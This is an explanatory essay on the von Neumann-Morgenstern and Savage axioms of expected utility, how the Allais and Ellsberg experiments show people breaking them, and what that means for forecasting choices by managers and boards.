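# Where the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms fail to describe human choice, and what this means for predicting organisations led by people

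## What the axioms say and what a forecaster gains from them

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and published the proof of its main theorem in the second edition, in 1947. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, the axioms, chooses as if she had given every outcome a number and then picked the option with the highest average number. The theory is attractive to someone who must forecast what a manager, a company board or an AI system trained to imitate people will choose, because a few observed choices are enough to predict many others. This works only if people meet the axioms, at least roughly, and experimenters have known since the 1950s that people sometimes do not. It is harder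 to determine how much this damages forecasts, especially forecasts about organisations that people lead.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theory treats every option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. Two lotteries P and R can be mixed into a third, αP + (1−α)R, which gives the chooser P with probability α and R otherwise. Only the final probabilities matter, so a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance at a prize is the same as a 25% chance at the prize. P ≽ Q means that the chooser finds P at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q that she strictly prefers P, and P ~ Q that she is indifferent.

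Completeness means that for any two lotteries P and Q, P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P, or both. Under this axiom, a graduate with two job offers must either prefer one or consider them equally good, which rules out finding them impossible to compare.

Under transitivity, if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car also prefers the train to the car. Without transitivity, there may be no best option for a forecaster to name.

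Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries with P ≻ Q ≻ R, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that Q ~ pP + (1−p)R. Take a shopper who can buy a kettle next door or drive across town to buy it for less. The cheaper kettle is the best outcome, the more expensive one is in the middle, and a fatal crash on the way is by far the worst. Most people drive because the chance of a crash is tiny. They would buy next door if it were large, and at some chance in between they would be indifferent. The axiom excludes a person who considers some outcome so bad that they would refuse any chance of it, however small.

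The independence axiom matters most. Under it, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1−α)R ≽ αQ + (1−α)R, for any third lottery R and any α above 0 and up to 1. The HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a page on the history of economic thought, has a good everyday example. One travel agency gives away a ticket to Paris, another a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then change their offer so that with 20% probability you get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. You should still pick the Paris agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but you never get both. If you get the vouchers, they are the same whichever agency you chose, and if you don't, you get the ticket, and you prefer the one to Paris.

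The same page also includes a case where the axiom describes people less well. In it, a free viewing of a film set in Paris replaces the vouchers. Someone who has just missed a trip to Paris may spend the film regretting her bad luck, while someone who has missed a trip to London may enjoy it. The film is then not quite the same prize at both agencies, and a real person might switch to London to avoid the disappointment.

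Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms in 1944. The economists Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson each proposed it in the early 1950s, and Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that the original axioms already implied it. According to the HET Website, independence is the axiom most likely to fail in practice. Some researchers also claim to have found violations of transitivity, but there is very little evidence against continuity.

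### The theorem

Suppose a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms. Then there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she prefers P to Q exactly when P has the higher expected utility:

U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of P and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by a sum of this kind satisfies all four axioms. Every maximiser of expected utility therefore obeys independence, so if a person reliably violates it, no utility function of any shape fits her choices among those lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that this is why experimenters have mostly tested the axioms one by one rather than the formula directly.

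The proof constructs the utility function by first giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome x in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the probability of the best in that gamble becomes u(x). By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best is the sum above. A higher probability of the best outcome is better, so the sums rank the lotteries.

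The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u fits a person's choices, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Utility is therefore fixed except for its scale and zero point. Without a further assumption, a forecaster cannot tell from two people's utilities which of them wants a thing more, or add the two together. Several economists of the time, including Samuelson, suspected von Neumann and Morgenstern of reviving the old idea of utility as a measure of satisfaction. HET Website answers that preferences between lotteries come first and the numbers are worked out from them. In the next example, a project gets the higher number because the manager prefers it.

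### A forecast worked through

Let u(0) = 0 and u(10 million) = 1. A forecaster learns that a manager is indifferent between a sure gain of 4 million and a 60% chance of 10 million with nothing otherwise. The two options must have equal expected utility, so

u(4 million) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The manager now faces a new choice. Project A has a 50% chance of yielding 10 million, and Project B has a 90% chance of yielding 4 million. Each otherwise yields nothing. A has an expected utility of 0.5 and B has 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the theory predicts that she will choose B. A forecaster who looked only at average money would have predicted A, which is worth 5 million on average against 3.6 million for B. The manager's caution is consistent with the axioms, which allow any attitude to risk that a utility function can express.

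The choice of utility scale does not change the forecast. If u(0) = 100 and u(10 million) = 300 instead, 4 million has a utility of 220, Project A has an expected utility of 200 and Project B has 208, so the forecast is still B.

The forecast depends on the independence axiom. The manager regards 4 million as equal to a 60% chance of 10 million. By independence, she must regard a 90% chance of 4 million as equal to a 90% chance of that 60% chance, which is a 54% chance of 10 million. That is better than the 50% chance in Project A. If people do not carry their preferences over in this way when the odds shrink, the forecast has no basis, however carefully the forecaster asked the first question.

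The manager's one answer determines every choice among the infinitely many lotteries that pay nothing, 4 million or 10 million. Each further amount requires one more question. With ten possible amounts, eight answers are enough once the best and worst amounts have been assigned utilities.

Small errors in those answers can also change the forecast. If the manager was actually indifferent at 55% rather than 60%, Project B drops to 0.495 and the forecast changes to A. A wrong forecast may therefore mean either that she broke an axiom or that the forecaster measured her preferences badly.

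### Ought, do, and as if

People who defend or attack the theory may mean any of three claims: that people ought to obey the axioms, that they do obey them, or that a forecaster can predict their choices as if they did. The first claim is normative, so observing behaviour can test only the other two, which are descriptive.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), wanted the axioms mainly to "police my own decisions for consistency". He compared them to logic: people often make logical mistakes, and nobody rejects logic because of them. He also imagined a critic who reasons perfectly well but breaks the axioms because they offend his taste, and admitted that he could not really refute him and could offer only his own experience. When Savage noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had caught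 himself in a contradiction, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. This is one man's reaction, and not everyone shares his view of the norm. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, held that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which likens a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and that other arguments are sometimes more convincing.

Savage thought much less of his axioms as a description of behaviour. He called them a "crude and shallow empirical theory", practical in suitably limited domains, and added that everyone uses parts of it to predict other people. This is close to the third claim, which is weaker than the second. One counterexample that holds up is enough to refute the second claim, that people obey the axioms without exception. The third is only that the theory predicts people well enough for a forecaster, so the test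 is how often its predictions come true on new choices and whether a rival theory does better.

Much of the early quarrel over the theory came from mixing these up, and the two sides never found common ground. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, finds that Savage and the economist Milton Friedman took the axioms as general characterisations of choice, while their critics, including Samuelson and the French economist Maurice Allais, read each axiom as an exact claim that a single observation could refute.

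The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's choices, so neither descriptive claim requires her to calculate anything. The manager may decide by instinct, or by asking a colleague, and still be predictable from her utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a bolder claim, that people really have degrees of belief and desire that drive what they do, but a forecaster doesn't need it.

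### Savage and unknown odds

So far we have assumed that the chooser knows the probabilities, a condition decision theorists call risk. Outside a casino, she often does not know some of them, and this is called ambiguity. For example, a board considering a merger does not know the probability that a regulator will approve it.

Savage worked out the probabilities from choices as well. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe his system as a union of two older ideas. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived a person's probabilities from the bets she accepts, taking the value of money for granted, while von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived her utilities, taking the probabilities for granted. Savage derived both. He replaced lotteries with acts, each of which has a definite consequence for every way the world might turn out. His own illustration is a man holding two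 unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. The man will win a dollar if he correctly names a good egg, and both eggs will be replaced with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If he bets on the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. One of Savage's axioms is that the size of the prize does not change which event a person bets on, which keeps belief separate from desire. Something like a coin that the person firmly believes is fair helps turn these comparisons into numbers. A director who is equally willing to bet on the merger or on two heads in a row gives the merger a probability of one quarter. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if she had exactly one set of personal probabilities and a utility function, and maximised expected utility. As MIT's *14.12 Game Theory Lecture Notes Theory of Choice* point out, acts can then be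 treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method applies.

The axiom that stands in for independence is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The formal axiom goes further than this. Write fEh for the act that matches f if event E happens and matches h if it does not. Then

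fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Under the axiom, where two acts have the same consequence, the choice between them does not depend on what that consequence is. Pawitan and Lee fairly object that the businessman compares only two acts, while the axiom concerns four. They prefer the example of a race between three horses, A, B and C. Bet f pays $100 if A wins, bet g pays $100 if B wins, and neither pays anything if C wins. Bets f′ and g′ are the same as f and g, except that each also pays $100 if C wins.

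If C wins, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′, so C should not affect either choice. Someone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′. When the probabilities are known, this principle is equivalent to the independence axiom.

It sounds hard to dispute, and Savage knew of almost no other principle of decision that people accept so readily. Yet people break it in the Allais choices, where they know the odds, and in the choices that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, where they don't know some of the odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility still has wide support as a standard for how people should choose, but few specialists now accept it as an adequate description of what people do, largely because of these cases and the experiments that followed.

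## The first test: the Allais choices, where the odds are known

The Allais choices are two questions, each with a safer and a riskier option. The first offers 1 million for sure, or a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. The second offers an 11% chance of 1 million or a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first question and the chance of 5 million in the second. Either choice is reasonable by itself, but no utility function gives both chosen options a higher expected utility than their alternatives.

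### Why the two answers conflict

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the sure million if

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

In the second question, she takes the 11% chance of 1 million if

0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0).

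Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

This is the same inequality as before, so she should take the safer option both times if it holds, and the riskier option both times if the right-hand side is larger. Choosing the sure million and then the 10% chance of 5 million would require 0.11u(1) to be both larger and smaller than the right-hand side. Caution does not explain this pair of choices. A cautious person may well prefer a sure million to a gamble worth 1.39 million on average, but she should then also take the 11% chance of 1 million.

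The conflict is easier to see if 100 numbered tickets decide the outcome.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safer option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First question, riskier option | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| Second question, safer option | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second question, riskier option | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

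Within each question, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option you choose, so only the last eleven can give you a reason to prefer one option. Those eleven present the same choice in both questions. The questions differ only in what the first 89 tickets pay, which is 1 million in the first question and nothing in the second. Economists therefore call the reversal the common consequence effect.

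To show that the independence axiom is the one that fails, *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2018) introduces an extra lottery that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In both questions, the riskier option includes an 11% chance of playing this lottery, and the safer option includes an 11% chance of 1 million. Within each question, the remaining 89% is the same for both options. Independence therefore reduces each question to a choice between 1 million and the extra lottery, so the answer should be the same in both. The argument also assumes that only the final probabilities matter. Someone who rejected this assumption could give the two conflicting answers and still obey independence.

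Allais also devised a second pair of questions, which shows the common ratio effect. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, illustrate it with figures that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979. People choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Both winning probabilities have shrunk to a quarter of what they were. If u(0) = 0, the first choice means that

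u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000),

and the second means that

0.25u(3,000) < 0.20u(4,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.80u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

The earlier forecast about the manager relied on this step when it treated a 90% chance of 4 million as equal to a 54% chance of 10 million. If she shows the common ratio effect, she will prefer the 54% chance. She might even prefer the 50% chance in Project A, which would make the forecast wrong.

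### What Allais meant to show

Allais presented his objections at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, where he led a French school against an American one headed by Samuelson and Savage. *A Million for Sure*, a popular account on George Szpiro's website, describes how Allais put the two questions to Savage over lunch. Savage chose the sure million and then the chance of 5 million, and was deeply disturbed when Allais pointed out that these choices violated Savage's own theory.

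The same account presents the episode as a lesson about human fallibility. Mongin studied the conference in detail and rejects this reading. Allais said he was concerned with the "rational man" and not the "real man". He claimed that very prudent people would choose the sure million and then the 5 million, and he thought this was rational. He was therefore disputing the normative claim that rational people must obey the axioms. Samuelson and Savage each replied by arguing that the example should not count against that claim. Decision theorists did not begin to treat the example mainly as evidence about behaviour until around the end of the 1970s.

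A forecaster need not decide whether Allais was right about rationality, but if he was, there is no reason to expect the pattern to disappear when people are clever or think carefully. Allais also suspected that the problem was not limited to choices that include a certain outcome. *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes Munier's summary that attitudes to risk change "from a given individual between different patterns of risk" as well as from one person to another. Utilities measured with one kind of lottery might therefore mislead a forecaster about how people will choose in another kind.

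### How often the patterns appear

People who answer both questions can give four patterns of answers. Choosing the safer option twice or the riskier option twice fits expected utility. The Allais pattern is the safer option and then the riskier one. The reverse pattern, the riskier option and then the safer one, violates independence just as much. Researchers usually report the effect when the Allais pattern is more common than the reverse by more than chance would explain.

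Two re-analyses pooled the choices from earlier experiments on this basis. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) covered the common consequence effect, with 81 experiments from 29 studies. The other covered the common ratio effect, with 14,909 pairs of answers from 143 experimental designs in 39 articles.

| | Common consequence effect | Common ratio effect |
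|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| No clear effect | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

These are shares of experiments, so we can learn little from them about how many people break the axiom. In a Dutch experiment with small imaginary payoffs, only 4 of 79 students broke it. All four showed the Allais pattern, so the experiment counts as a finding of the effect, although expected utility fitted 95% of the students. At the other extreme, Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people a similar pair of questions in 1979. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) reports that 59 of them took the safer option in the question that offered a sure thing and only 12 did in the other, so more than half must have switched.

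The experimenter's choice of numbers accounts for much of the spread. Allais's riskier option takes 11 percentage points of probability from the 1 million prize and moves 10 to the 5 million prize and 1 to nothing. The chances of winning in the second question are therefore 11% and 10%, which look almost the same, so many people may choose the larger prize. If the riskier option instead moved 25 points up and 25 down, the second question would offer a 50% chance of the smaller prize or a 25% chance of the larger one, a difference that is hard to overlook. Experiments with even splits like this often find the reverse effect. In one, with a top prize of about $34, 44% of people showed the reverse pattern and 4% showed the Allais pattern.

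The Allais pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the prizes were 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, so a person who took the sure thing gave up very little. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that raising the middle prize by a tenth of the top prize adds about 2 percentage points to the share of people who show the pattern. Stating the options as plain probabilities, rather than in stages or as counts (such as 10 balls out of 100), adds about 14 points. They suggest that stages and counts make the questions easier to think about. Students show the pattern about as often as other people.

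The common ratio effect depends even more on presentation. Stating the odds as plain probabilities adds about 21 points to the effect. Prizes close to each other again favour it, but the strongest influence is how far the odds shrink. Shrinking them to a hundredth of their original level, as in Allais's own example, adds about 13 points compared with shrinking them to a quarter, which is typical of the experiments. Many theorists explain this by probability weighting, in which people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The forecast about the manager involved odds that shrank only to nine tenths, so that forecast is probably safer than one that uses her choices between sure things to predict what she will do about long shots.

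In both re-analyses, larger imaginary payoffs make the Allais pattern more common, but the results differ for real money. Multiplying real payoffs by ten adds about 11 points to the Allais pattern in the common consequence experiments and subtracts about 12 in the common ratio experiments, although the second estimate is not statistically reliable after allowing for similarities among people in the same country. Most of the real payoffs were also small. The top prize was no more than $34 in half the common ratio designs that used real money, so they provide little evidence about decisions over large sums.

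Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the common consequence effect is "a fragile empirical finding". This is fair if it means that the effect won't appear in every pair of questions. But expected utility can still fail where the usual effect is absent, because the reverse effect also violates independence and would also make a forecast wrong. The percentages in the table also depend on which designs researchers chose. More designs with even splits would have made the common consequence effect look weaker, and more with long odds would have made the common ratio effect look stronger.

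### A test with large sums

Economists have often argued that people will obey the axioms once enough money is at stake. Allais expected larger stakes to have the opposite effect, and chose 100 million francs so that the prize would be large compared with the person's wealth. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 955 students in Nairobi, where a research budget buys much larger incentives than in a rich country. In the low-stakes version, the sure amount was 100 Kenyan shillings and the top prize was 500. In the high-stakes version, both were a hundred times larger, making the top prize 50,000 shillings, or about $400. The students reported an average income of 13,782 shillings a month.

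Gneezy and colleagues randomly assigned everyone who played for real money to answer one of the two questions, then compared the two groups. They did this because if people answer both questions and a coin toss decides which one counts, the sure option is no longer sure, since they receive it only if its question comes up. Under expected utility, the same share of each group should choose the safer option, apart from chance and error. Students with imaginary stakes answered both questions.

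| | Safer option, first question | Safer option, second question | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High stakes, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Low stakes, imaginary | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High stakes, imaginary | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

Higher stakes made people more cautious in both questions. Expected utility can explain that, since a utility function may bend more sharply at large amounts. It cannot explain the gap between the two questions, which more than doubled when the real stakes rose. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.024). Haste is a poor explanation, because students took longer to decide when more money was at stake (a median of 137 seconds, up from 118). Gneezy and colleagues argue that random errors are also a poor explanation, because they would have hidden part of the gap at high stakes. The gap appeared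 even though they described the odds as balls with prizes written on them, which usually weakens the effect.

The low-stakes results show why experiments with small sums can make the theory look better than it is. Only about one student in seven took the sure 100 shillings. When almost everybody gambles in the first question, few people can switch from the safer option to the riskier one, so the answers will look consistent even if many of the same people would reverse their preference with a year's salary at stake. The Dutch students who obeyed the axiom so well were also asked about small sums.

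Gneezy and colleagues also conclude that large imaginary stakes predict behaviour under large real stakes better than small real stakes do. This is clearly true of how often people chose the safer option, but the evidence is weaker for the gap itself. The gap with large real stakes differed by 6.7 points from the gap with large imaginary stakes and by 14.4 points from the gap with small real stakes, but the experiment was too small to show that the imaginary stakes really predict the gap better. People also underestimated how often they would choose the safer option. In the second question, 17.0% said they would take it at high stakes, while 31.8% did so when the money was real.

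The experiment used one set of odds and students from two universities in one city. Nobody answered both questions for real money, so we cannot tell which people would have switched. It is still the best evidence available on large sums, and it goes against the idea that large sums make people obey the axiom.

### Certainty or the fear of getting nothing

The usual explanation of the Allais pattern is that people find certainty especially attractive. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues noticed that the standard questions cannot establish this, because the sure million is both the only certain option of the four and the only one that cannot leave you with nothing. People may instead be avoiding zero, which would produce the same answers. The choices in Nairobi fit both explanations.

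To separate them, Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues asked six questions using the 100 tickets. On eleven of the tickets, the safer option paid $8, while the riskier one paid $10 on ten of them and nothing on the last. The other 89 tickets paid the same under both options, and this shared amount was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20, depending on the question. The safer option guarantees a fixed amount only when the shared amount is $8, so someone drawn to certainty should take it there and gamble in the other five questions. Someone who dreads getting nothing should gamble only when the shared amount is $0, because then both options could pay nothing, and should take the safer option in the other five.

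Of 96 people, 50 answered as expected utility predicts, 13 answered exactly as someone avoiding any chance of winning nothing would, and none answered as someone drawn to certainty would. An online version used Allais's original hypothetical payoffs, in the millions, and added one question. Of its 153 participants, 30 gave answers that fitted avoidance of zero and 10 gave answers that fitted attraction to certainty.

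They then replaced some of the zeros with $1. If people merely disliked small prizes, this should hardly matter, since $1 is close to nothing next to prizes in the millions. In the online version, the share of people giving the zero-avoiding answers fell from 20% to 13%, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.07). In the version with small prizes, it fell from 14% to 3%. The common ratio effect changed too. Among 198 people in Australia, 13% showed the usual pattern and 7% the reverse when the lowest prize was nothing. When it was $1, 11% showed each pattern.

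One result points the other way. When the same 198 people answered common consequence questions, the Allais pattern was clearly more common than the reverse only when the lowest prize was $1. But these answers were poor in quality, since about 19% of people made choices that amounted to preferring less money to more, nearly as many as showed the Allais pattern. Most of the experiments also used prizes of a few dollars. Avoiding zero is therefore a serious explanation but not an established one, particularly for large sums.

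The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose a supplier's owner must choose between two contracts with uncertain payoffs, only one of which could leave the supplier with no income. If the effect comes from an attraction to certainty, it should not appear here. If it comes from avoiding zero, she may turn down the contract that could pay nothing, even where her other choices suggest she would accept it. Adding a small guaranteed fee to that contract might then change her mind.

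### Running the test

Four pairs of questions cover the main points. The amounts below are in dollars, and the chooser gets nothing unless the table says otherwise.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1 million for sure | 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million |
| 1b | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |
| 2a | 1 million for sure | 25% chance of 2.5 million, 50% chance of 1 million |
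| 2b | 50% chance of 1 million | 25% chance of 2.5 million |
| 3a | 3 million for sure | 80% chance of 4 million |
| 3b | 25% chance of 3 million | 20% chance of 4 million |
| 4a | 3 million for sure | 80% chance of 4 million, otherwise 1 dollar |
| 4b | 25% chance of 3 million, otherwise 1 dollar | 20% chance of 4 million, otherwise 1 dollar |

Someone who maximises expected utility gives the same kind of answer, safer or riskier, to both questions in a pair. Pair 1 is Allais's own. Pair 2 has the even split that often produces the reverse effect, so it shows whether a person passes or fails pair 1 only because 11% and 10% look alike. Pair 3 has Kahneman and Tversky's odds, and pair 4 repeats it without the zero. A version of pair 3 with much longer odds, such as a 1% chance of 3 million against a 0.8% chance of 4 million, would help in forecasting choices about rare events.

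The amounts should match the size of the decision being forecast, so a manager who approves projects worth 10 million should be asked about projects of that size. You usually cannot pay such sums. In that case, large imaginary amounts are a better guide than small real ones, though people are likely to be more cautious in reality than they say. Gneezy and colleagues recommend piloting both and finding out why if the answers differ. If you do pay, each person should get only one question, and the answers should be compared between groups. This shows how a population chooses, so to predict one particular manager you need to ask her both questions and accept that the stakes are imaginary.

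The test should state the odds in the form she will see. If her board papers give percentages, the test should too. If you don't know which form that is, you could give some people percentages and others counts out of 100, because changing the format can shift answers by as much as the Allais effect. The test should also put the questions in random order, separate the two questions in each pair, and begin by checking that people understand what they could win.

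The next step is to count how many people chose each of the four patterns. If we know only that the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse, we can't tell whether 5% or 60% of people broke the axiom. The total share who broke it doesn't show which of the two patterns was more common, and a forecaster needs to know that to correct a prediction.

One pair of questions proves little. A person who gives the Allais pattern once may have made a mistake or been close to indifferent, and might have leaned the other way in pair 2. Someone who takes the safer option both times may have been too cautious to take either riskier option at those prizes. In that case, an experimenter can raise the top prize in 1a and 1b in small steps and note where she switches to the riskier option. Under expected utility, she should switch at the same prize in both questions. If she needs 20 million to give up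 the sure million but only 6 million to give up the 11% chance, she breaks the axiom, and the gap between the two prizes measures by how much.

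## The second test: the Ellsberg choices, where some odds are unknown

In the Allais choices, people know every probability. Daniel Ellsberg asked what happens when they know only some of them. His best-known example uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball without looking, and its colour decides whether you win.

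### One urn with three colours

You choose one bet from each of two pairs.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| First pair, bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Second pair, bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Second pair, bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people most often choose red from the first pair and black or yellow from the second. Both bets have known odds, since red wins with probability 1/3 and black or yellow with probability 2/3. The other two bets have unknown odds, since the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing red or yellow anything from 1/3 to 1.

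Suppose the chooser acts on some probability b that the ball is black. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − b. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $100 to nothing maximises expected utility by choosing the bet that is more likely to win. Choosing red over black therefore means that

1/3 > b.

Choosing black or yellow over red or yellow means that

2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b),

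which simplifies to b > 1/3. No value of b satisfies both inequalities.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function, so even a strong dislike of risk can't explain the choices. Nor can a belief that there are few black balls, because someone who believes that must also think there are many yellow ones, and should then bet on red or yellow. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He still considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and described it with a simple rule that gives extra weight to the least favourable odds the chooser thinks possible.

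Some people choose black first and then "red or yellow", seeking the ambiguity that the majority avoids. Their choices violate the theory just as much, because b would again have to be both above and below 1/3. Ellsberg thought these choices no less reasonable.

### Two urns

The other version uses two urns of 100 balls. The known urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the unknown urn has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people would rather draw from the known urn. If black wins instead, most people still prefer the known urn. The first choice implies that they think the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 1/2, and the second implies the same for black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

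With a small change, the test needs only one question. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022), people picked a winning colour and then chose which of two bags to draw from, each containing two chips. The known bag had one chip of each colour, and drawing the winning colour from it paid €10. Drawing it from the unknown bag paid €10.20. Whatever someone believes about the unknown bag, she must consider at least one of the colours 50% likely or more. If she bets on that colour, the unknown bag gives her odds at least as good as the known bag and a larger prize. No probability estimate can therefore explain choosing the known bag, which means giving up money to know the odds.

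### Which axioms the choices break

Strictly speaking, the usual Ellsberg choices don't violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The four axioms concern lotteries, which have stated probabilities, and a bet on black isn't a lottery in this sense because the probability of drawing black isn't given. A person can therefore obey all four axioms whenever she knows the odds and still make the Ellsberg choices.

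These choices violate the sure-thing principle, which Savage relied on to supply the missing probabilities. The three-colour urn has the same structure as the race between horses A, B and C, with red as A, black as B and yellow as C. Under the principle, someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". The two-urn choices are a less precise test. Ellsberg argued that they violate the sure-thing principle, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive, or both.

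Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published another version of the theory in 1963, in which the prize for each event can itself be a lottery with known odds. Their independence axiom has the same form as the von Neumann-Morgenstern one but applies to these more general bets. To see how the two-urn choices break it, let R be the bet on red from the unknown urn and B the bet on black from it, and suppose that the chooser finds R and B equally good. By independence, mixing each of them half and half with B leaves them equally good, so

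½R + ½B ~ ½B + ½B = B.

The mixture on the left gives her a 50% chance of $100 whether the ball is red or black. Her chance is therefore 50% whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is as good as a bet on the known urn. She must therefore find B as good as a bet on the known urn, yet she prefers the known urn.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used similar reasoning in 1961 to defend the axioms. If you have to bet on the unknown urn, he argued, you can toss a coin to choose your colour and you will win half the time whatever the urn contains, so the unknown proportion shouldn't bother you. Ellsberg replied that adding a coin changes the choice he had asked about.

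Economists have good reason to treat the Ellsberg choices as the second failure of expected utility, even though these choices don't violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and when these aren't given, a forecaster has to infer them from people's choices. If a person's choices don't reveal any probabilities, the forecaster cannot do the calculation.

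### What this does to a forecast about a board

Suppose a director is indifferent between betting that a regulator will approve a merger and taking a lottery with a 40% chance of the same prize. Following Savage, a forecaster gives approval a probability of 40% and refusal 60%, and predicts that she would rather bet on refusal than take a lottery with a 50% chance. But she values the bet on refusal the same as a 45% chance, so she takes the lottery. More careful questions about approval would not have corrected the forecast, because her figures for approval and refusal add up to 85%, and no single probability of approval fits both.

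Organisations face unknown odds more often than they face the Allais problem. An insurer with records of thousands of similar fires knows the odds reasonably well, but a board considering a merger, a new product or a lawsuit usually has no such records. The Allais choices become relevant only once the board's members have settled on some probabilities.

Rejecting the merger doesn't show that a board is averse to ambiguity. Its members may think approval is unlikely, and a committee can also look averse to ambiguity when none of its members is. To detect ambiguity aversion, a forecaster needs to see how people bet on both sides of the same event, as with the director.

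### How common ambiguity aversion is

We can't estimate from Ellsberg's own evidence how many people make these choices. He put the bets to colleagues and seminar audiences and gave them time to think, because he wanted to know whether reasonable people would stand by answers that broke the axioms. Paul Samuelson's answers obeyed the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Savage also broke them and kept his choices, although he thought people should correct their Allais answers.

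Later experimenters counted how many people made the Ellsberg choices. Besides the experiment with two chips in a bag, two others measured how much money each bet was worth to people. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people at a Canadian university for the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on each urn. A computer then made a random offer, and anyone whose price was below the offer sold the bet for the offered amount, which gave people a reason to state their true price. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, had French students choose between each bet and a series of guaranteed amounts of money.

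| | People | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baillon and colleagues | 84 | €10 or €10.20 | 50% gave up the larger prize to know the odds |
| Halevy | 142 | $2 or $20 | 80% valued the known and unknown urns differently |
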